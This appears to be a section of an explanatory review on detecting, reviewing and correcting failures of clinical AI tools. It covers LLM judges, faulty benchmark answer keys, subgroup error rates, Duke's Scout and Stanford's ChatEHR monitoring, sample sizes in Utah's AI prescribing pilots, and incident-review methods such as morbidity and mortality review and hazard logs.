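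The length of a trace may also affect the count, because a shorter trace gives the judge less to criticise. The judge found 16 errors in Qwen3 Next 80B's traces and two in Claude Opus 4.6's, but Qwen wrote nearly 11 times as many words. Qwen made 2.6 errors per 100,000 words and Claude made 3.5, although the rate per case matters more to a patient.

Yes-or-no questions could make LLM judges more reliable. In *A rubric landscape*, using them instead of broad ratings raised raw agreement among 12 judges by an average of 0.45. A researcher could ask whether the model gave a final diagnosis without requesting a test it had called necessary, rather than asking which bias the trace shows. Physicians could then check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged traces to find the judge's false alarms and missed errors.

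### When the answer key is wrong

Coders normally start from answers that a benchmark has marked wrong. If the reference answer is wrong, they explain a mistake that the model didn't make. A physician-led review of MedCalc-Bench by Ye, Tawfik and colleagues estimated that about 27% of the original reference answers were probably wrong.

If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the reference answers to 27% of them are faulty, a model that is actually right 90% of the time will make 73 real errors on the 730 sound questions. On the other 270, it will give 243 correct answers that the benchmark marks wrong and 27 wrong answers. The benchmark therefore records 343 failures, 71% of which are correct answers. That share rises to 90% for a model that is right 97% of the time, so faulty reference answers account for more of the recorded failures as models improve.

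Such faults can also look like recurring model errors, because one faulty rule affects every similar question. The calculator program that misspelt "liver disease" never gave patients the points for that condition. A model that scored them correctly would seem to overestimate risk in liver disease, and a coder might label this a knowledge gap. When a question asked for a correction that didn't apply to the patient, a model that rightly declined to calculate it could appear to have ignored instructions.

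LLM judges are especially likely to mistake a flaw in the reference for an error in the answer if they are told that the answer is wrong. Yan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 this and asked it to find the underlying failure, with no option to report that the reference was at fault. Two physicians had checked a sample of the scoring criteria, and one rejected 4% while the other rejected 9%. Faulty criteria are probably more common among the 100 lowest-scoring answers, since a bad criterion lowers the score.

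Yan and colleagues argue that poor questions don't explain the low scores, because different models failed on different cases. But the average overlap between two models' 100 worst cases was 0.24, which means they shared about 39. Chance alone would produce about four in a benchmark of 2,756 cases. A physician should check the shared cases first for faulty references, though they may simply be hard.

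The most practical safeguard is to have a physician check the question and its reference answer before anyone codes the failure, and to include "faulty question" among the types. Chiu and colleagues' nine coding errors served a similar purpose. Reviewers should also check some answers marked correct, because a wrong answer can match a faulty reference.

### Errors concentrated in one group of patients

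An average error rate can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom have chronic kidney disease. Kidney disease can raise troponin without a heart attack, and the model tends to misread those results.

| Patients | Errors before update | Errors after update |
|---|---|---|
| Without kidney disease (900) | 27 (3%) | 12 (1.3%) |
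| With kidney disease (100) | 23 (23%) | 28 (28%) |
| All (1,000) | 50 (5%) | 40 (4%) |

The overall error rate can fall from 5% to 4% while the model gets worse for patients with kidney disease. A list of error types might not show this either. If the coders filed the errors under "misread laboratory result", they would see a common failure but not that more than half of the cases came from a tenth of the patients. They would need to record each patient's relevant conditions along with the type of error, then calculate an error rate for each group of patients.

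Small groups make such rates uncertain. With 23 errors among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%, so the rise to 28 after the update could be chance. With two errors among ten patients, the range would be 6% to 51%. PhysicianBench has this problem in its results by specialty. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 38.9% of cardiology tasks and 18.8% of psychiatry and neurology tasks. But all the cardiology scores are multiples of one-eighteenth, which implies only six tasks with three attempts at each, so the result of a single task could move the score by 17 points.

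Looking at many groups also produces false alarms, since about one in 20 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance for a medical reason, as with troponin and kidney disease, and to treat any other difference as a lead to test on new patients.

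## Finding, reviewing and correcting failures in live use

Tests on past or invented cases show a hospital which failures to expect, but staff still have to notice them once a system is in use. Halamka and Cerrato describe a near-miss caught by a nurse, Adam Hart, in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* An AI alert indicated that a woman in a Nevada emergency department was developing sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to give her intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her kidneys weren't keeping up and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

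The patient's outcome alone would have given the hospital no reason to look at the alert. If Hart had followed the instruction and the patient had become breathless, staff might have blamed her kidney disease.

### Four ways to detect a failure

Hospitals and regulators have four main ways to find such events, and each has its own blind spots.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
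| Staff reports | Errors that someone noticed and connected with the AI | Plausible errors, and errors where nobody realised that AI was involved |
| Sampled chart review | Errors in ordinary cases, including cases that ended well | Rare errors, and anything that staff didn't write down |
| Log monitoring | Changes in inputs, outputs or patterns of use | Whether a particular answer was right |
| Public device-incident databases | Serious events that recur across hospitals | Most near-misses, and software that isn't regulated as a device |

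Staff reports contain the most detail about what happened, but they are a biased sample. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, point out that hospitals are more likely to identify a near-miss when clinicians recognise AI's part in it. A wrong sentence in an AI-written summary may pass through three more notes before it affects a prescription, and by then it looks like a human mistake.

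Public users also seem to be poor at detecting errors. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compared reviews of 1,000 leading medical chatbots with automated scores for hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported statements. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.07, and the researchers conclude that users rarely recognise or penalise clinical errors. However, the number of reviews rose almost exactly in line with the number of conversations, so popular chatbots collected more negative reviews whatever their quality. This weakens the comparison. The share of reviews that were negative would have been a fairer measure.

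A public database can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would see. In the United States, the FDA publishes reports about medical devices in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. But the database doesn't show how often each device was used, so 50 reports could mean that a product is dangerous or just that it is widely used. Mandatory reporting also doesn't cover decision-support software that is exempt from device regulation.

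### Monitoring at Duke and Stanford

Duke University's health system has published one of the more detailed accounts of live use. Its tool, Scout, searches one patient's record and answers questions about it, citing a source for each claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users submitted over 11 months. Duke keeps the usage logs partly for safety monitoring.

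After Duke opened Scout to more than 8,000 eligible accounts in July 2026, the logs recorded a rise in weekly users from 317 to 1,299 within two weeks, so any fault would have reached about four times as many clinicians. But the study didn't re-check the accuracy of the answers or follow what happened to patients.

For example, between May and July, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire record and replaced it with a two-year window. Searches of the whole record had cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. The logs record the saving, but not whether Scout now misses a drug reaction from four years ago. To find out, someone would have to run the same questions on the whole record and on the two-year window, then compare both sets of answers with the chart.

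Duke had checked accuracy earlier, in a randomised trial, where a manual review of 187 claims from Scout found no fabricated content. The true fabrication rate could still be as high as 1.6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, about 15% of answers containing ten claims would include at least one fabricated claim. The true rate may be far lower, but 187 claims are too few to show that.

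Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR does similar work. According to a column by Halamka and Cerrato, Stanford's team tracked 1,075 users across 23,000 sessions over a year and a half and found 0.73 hallucinations and 1.6 inaccuracies per summary. The column presents these rates as reassuring. If the hallucinations fell at random, about half of all summaries would contain at least one. If they clustered in a few summaries, the share would be smaller. The average also counts an invented allergy the same as an invented date for a routine colonoscopy, so a hospital needs the errors broken down by severity before it can decide what to fix.

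Scout and ChatEHR may be closer in accuracy than they appear, because Scout's errors are counted per claim and ChatEHR's per summary. If a ChatEHR summary makes 50 claims, 0.73 hallucinations per summary works out to about 1.5% of claims. Duke's sample was too small to rule out the same rate for Scout. Hospitals that want to compare tools should report errors both per claim and per summary.

### How many cases a reviewer has to check

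Utah's prescribing pilots make the sample size for physician review a matter of policy. In one, Nolla Health's system can prescribe topical acne treatments without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for 100 patients before it is issued. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample.

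If an error affects a proportion p of cases, independently of one another, the probability that n cases will include at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | Chance of at least one in 100 cases | Chance of at least one in 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2,995 |
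| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 29,956 |

The first 100 patients should therefore expose a frequent fault, but there is a 37% chance that none of them will show an error that occurs in 1 in 100 patients. An error that occurs in 1 in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing within 500 patients, or 45% if the second stage adds 500 patients to the first 100.

Whether this sample is large enough depends on how much harm a mistake could cause. A rare mistake with an acne cream will usually cause irritation at worst, and Utah has excluded oral drugs and severe acne from the pilot. The same sample would be far too small for a system that prescribes drugs that can be fatal in overdose.

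The figures in the table also depend on the physician recognising every error. If the physician misses half of them, the chance of detecting a 1-in-100 error in 100 cases falls from 63% to 39%, and the chance of detecting a 1-in-1,000 error in 500 cases falls from 39% to 22%. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians independently approve each prescription. A second physician helps most when the two tend to miss different errors.

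To advance, a system must also reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss no "hard stops", the rules that should block a prescription, for instance in pregnancy. Missing none is weak evidence of safety unless enough patients triggered a hard stop. If 1% of applicants are pregnant, 500 patients will include about five. A system that overlooks one pregnancy in five would still catch all five about a third of the time. An auditor could test this much faster by submitting several hundred invented pregnant patients. Utah has independent auditors stress-test the pilots' safeguards.

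Small groups caused a similar problem in another Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The original agreement let the system advance once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines. If a group made up 5% of requests, the old rule would have covered about 12 of its prescriptions. An error affecting one in 20 of the group's prescriptions would have had only a 46% chance of appearing among those 12, but would almost certainly appear among 250.

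That improvement takes time. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September and that its AI completed fewer than 600. The 2,317 requests average about 12 for each of the roughly 190 medicines on the list. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but there are too few cases to learn much about rare harms from any one drug.

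Agreement rates also don't measure how serious the disagreements are. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires the psychiatric company Legion Health to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system could meet both thresholds whether those 13 disagreements were trivial differences of opinion or dangerous renewals, so the state also has to read them.

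Once a pilot reaches the sampling stage, rare errors can go undetected for a long time. The state describes monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions, while ASCO describes a weekly sample. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000. A random 10% audit has about a one-in-ten chance each month of including that error, so on average about ten patients would receive a wrong prescription before a reviewer saw one.

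In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects that this makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description, and review after the fact can't protect the patient whose prescription was wrong. But reviewing every prescription forever would give up much of the convenience, and a physician who approves hundreds of correct ones in a row may stop looking closely.

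A better plan would add targeted review to the random sample. Reviewers could read every case that involves a patient complaint, an unusual combination of findings or a rarely used drug. Utah already requires full review of reported adverse events, and a severe event returns the system to complete human oversight. A major model update should also restart the count, because the earlier cases came from a different system.

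### Reviewing a single failure

After an error is found, reviewers still need to work out why it happened. Mui and colleagues propose adapting the morbidity and mortality review to failures that involve AI. Their five-step process starts with detection and intake, continues through evidence preservation and review, and ends with tracking the correction.

At intake, the clinician fills in a short form covering the patient's situation, the question put to the AI, its answer, what a safe answer would have been, and what harm occurred or could have occurred. The clinician doesn't have to work out the cause. An investigator later adds technical details, such as the model version, the tool's approved use and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem.

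The hospital then preserves the prompt, the output, the version, what the clinician saw and any logs. Someone other than the tool's developers should be able to verify those logs. Duke's security review raised this point about Scout, so the team began sending prompts and responses to a separate hospital system. If records are missing, the review still proceeds, but the gap becomes a finding that needs its own correction.

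A group with clinical, technical, safety and pharmacy expertise then reconstructs the event. Mui and colleagues want it to be independent of the people who develop the AI or manage its vendors. The group asks where the risk entered, which could be the patient's data, the model, the screen, the clinician's reading of the advice or the hospital's procedures. Each correction gets a named owner and a deadline. The group also classifies the event in four parts:

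- The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness.
- The mechanism is the process by which the AI or the workflow created risk.
- The clinical pathway is the effect on care.
- The corrective action is the change that the group assigns.

The first example is a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis seeing a new primary care doctor. Her outside records list 10 mg of methotrexate by mouth but not how often she takes it. Her pill bottle says daily, and she asks for a refill. Patients take methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, so a daily dose would give her seven times the intended amount and could destroy her bone marrow or kill her. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended refilling 10 mg daily, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks.

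| Part | Classification of the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete outside records, and a bottle with daily instructions |
| Mechanism | The model deferred to the bottle and didn't recognise the hazard |
| Clinical pathway | A prescription that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of methotrexate frequency, verification of outside records, pharmacist review of high-risk refills and monitoring of similar cases |

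The mechanism here combines two explanations that need different tests. The model may not associate methotrexate with weekly dosing, or it may have learned the rule but follow the printed label instead. An investigator could ask it how often patients with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug, then rerun the case without the instructions on the bottle. If it gives the right schedule both times, the label caused the error, and the model may be just as likely to follow wrong labels for other drugs.

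The main advantage of the automatic check is that it would protect this patient under either explanation. Such checks predate AI. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices has long recommended that ordering software default to weekly dosing for oral methotrexate. Reviewers should therefore find out whether the AI's recommendation bypasses the hospital's existing checks.

Evidence for the framework is still slight. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases, all about drugs, which they produced by prompting two commercial models, not from live care. Two of the four authors classified each case on all four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both knew the framework well and the cases contained textbook errors. The paper also prints one long description for each part instead of each reviewer's own wording, so it is unclear how similar two answers had to be to count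 as agreement. Agreement would probably be lower for a real event with missing logs and several possible causes, given how often ClinTraj's raters disagreed about harm.

The other four cases concern an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin, a child's antibiotic dose, a contraceptive for a woman who had had a blood clot, and surgery for a patient on long-term steroids. In all five, the decisive fact was in the prompt and the model didn't use it. The separate classifications obscure this pattern, and the paper assigns a different set of checks to each case. A hospital might do better to compare every recommendation with the patient's drugs, weight and history, since that could also catch errors nobody has reported yet.

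### Using a language model to draft the analysis

Reconstructing events takes expert time, so researchers have tested whether language models can help. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models 19 published incidents from a national reporting system for radiotherapy. The incidents were not selected as AI failures. Each model read the background and the account of the event, then wrote a root cause analysis with lessons and suggested actions. Five medical physicists, two per case, rated the results against analyses by a national expert panel.

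| Model | Share of the panel's causes found | Share of proposed causes on the panel's list | Share of proposed causes judged correct | Ratings that noted a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 70% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 70% | 88% | 32% |
| Grok 3 | 72% | 61% | 82% | 29% |
| o3 | 69% | 66% | 77% | 61% |

Encouragingly, the models proposed many causes that the physicists accepted but the panel hadn't listed, which accounts for the gap between the third and fourth columns. But the models missed between a fifth and a third of the panel's causes. The hallucinations were mostly unsupported details and rarely changed the suggested actions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

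In one case, a model produced no analysis despite firm instructions to provide one. The experts reviewed the case and found that the "incident" was a routine alert with no harm and no failure. The other three models had supplied root causes for it. The scoring gave the correct response a failing mark, as a benchmark with a faulty answer key would. For a safety committee, explaining a non-event is the more worrying kind of error, since a convincing explanation could lead to a pointless change in procedure.

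The published narratives also made the task easier than a real investigation. Someone had already gathered the facts, and the text may have contained clues to the causes. The reports may also have been in the models' training data. A model can't interview the staff or inspect the equipment, and investigating an incident caused by AI would also require the AI system's version and logs. Drafting is still a plausible use. The same group later processed 254 internal incidents to build a searchable database, which would make recurring causes easier to count. Mui and colleagues also accept AI help with coding large numbers of cases, but they leave the final classification and the choice of correction to people.

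### Anticipating failures before deployment

A hospital can use failure mode and effects analysis to identify possible failures, such as a mislabelled bottle, before they happen. A team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong. It rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings. The ratings below are invented.

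| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily methotrexate instead of weekly | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly in a summary | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |

The abbreviation ranks first by this arithmetic, even though the methotrexate error can kill. Teams should therefore act on any failure with a very high severity rating, whatever its product. The ratings are also guesses until the tool is in use. If live review uncovers a methotrexate error, the team might raise its likelihood from 2 to 4, which doubles the product to 280.

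The medical algorithmic audit, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, applied similar thinking to AI. The auditor maps the parts of a system that could contribute to an error and considers the consequences for patients, then searches for errors by reading through the system's mistakes, testing groups of patients separately and deliberately trying to make the system fail. A related study audited a highly accurate model that detects hip fractures on X-rays and found that it made more errors when patients had abnormal bones, as in Paget's disease. The method suits systems with a narrow output, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". A language model can go wrong in far more ways, so its auditors need reports from live use to keep adding to their list of possible errors.

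In England's National Health Service, two safety standards require a formal version of this list, called a hazard log. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. The log records each hazard, the measures that control it and the evidence that those measures work. The manufacturer or organisation then argues in a clinical safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the methotrexate hazard, the log might list the automatic frequency check as the control and its test results as the evidence.

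*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) argues that these standards assume software with predictable output and don't define how to document the transparency of AI or changes in its behaviour. It proposes adding evidence from explanation methods to the existing documents. Some of these methods would rank the inputs that most influenced a prediction, and staff would monitor whether those rankings shift over time. For language models, the paper also considers summaries of their reasoning traces.

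His proposal would avoid extra paperwork, but so far it is based on a simulated sepsis system. Its weakest part is the use of reasoning traces, because a plausible trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A test of behaviour would be stronger evidence. If the hospital submits 200 methotrexate requests with wrong or missing frequencies and the check stops every unsafe one, that result belongs in the hazard log whatever explanation the model gives.

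### Whether the correction worked

A completed corrective action is easy to confirm, but it doesn't prove that patients are safer. Suppose a hospital finds six daily-dosing errors in 3,000 methotrexate refills and introduces the frequency check. In the next quarter, it finds two errors in 1,000 refills. The count has fallen by two-thirds, but the rate is still two per 1,000, so the check may have had no effect.

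Even a quarter without errors could be luck. At the old rate, 500 refills would contain no errors 37% of the time. The hospital would need about 1,500 error-free refills in a row to bring that chance down to 5%. It also has to keep looking equally hard for errors. Reports often rise after a well-publicised review because staff know what to watch for, and they may fall later because staff lose interest.

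The hospital should track how often the model recommends daily methotrexate and how often that recommendation gets past the check. If only the second rate falls, the check is protecting patients but the model hasn't improved, so the hospital shouldn't remove the check or use the model where no check exists.

Retesting is a faster way to check a correction than waiting for new cases. The hospital can run the preserved prompt 50 times on the old system and 50 times on the corrected one. If the unsafe refill appears in 40 of the old system's runs and none of the corrected system's, the correction clearly works for that prompt. It may not work for a bottle labelled "one each morning", or for another drug with a weekly dose. The test set therefore needs reworded and related cases, and the people making the correction shouldn't see all of them in advance. The hospital can rerun the whole set whenever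 the vendor changes the model.

Corrections can also cause new errors, as they did in ClinTraj. A strict methotrexate rule could block the short daily courses that some cancer treatments require. An instruction to question every outside record could produce so many warnings that doctors stop reading them. To find such effects, the hospital should rerun cases that the system handled correctly before the correction, review a fresh sample of live cases, and count how often clinicians override the new check.

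Duke and Utah have both reported corrections, but neither account compares error rates before and after the changes. Before expanding Scout, Duke fixed the problems its security review had found. Utah removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list and tightened the rule for reducing supervision. Mui and colleagues also leave to future research whether their reviews reduce recurrence.

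Utah is well placed to make the comparison because companies in its pilots for new treatments must send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement with physicians, missed hard stops, referrals to clinicians and complaints. If those reports also gave the number of prescriptions for each drug and the date of each software change, the state could check whether an error became less common after a correction and whether another error replaced it.
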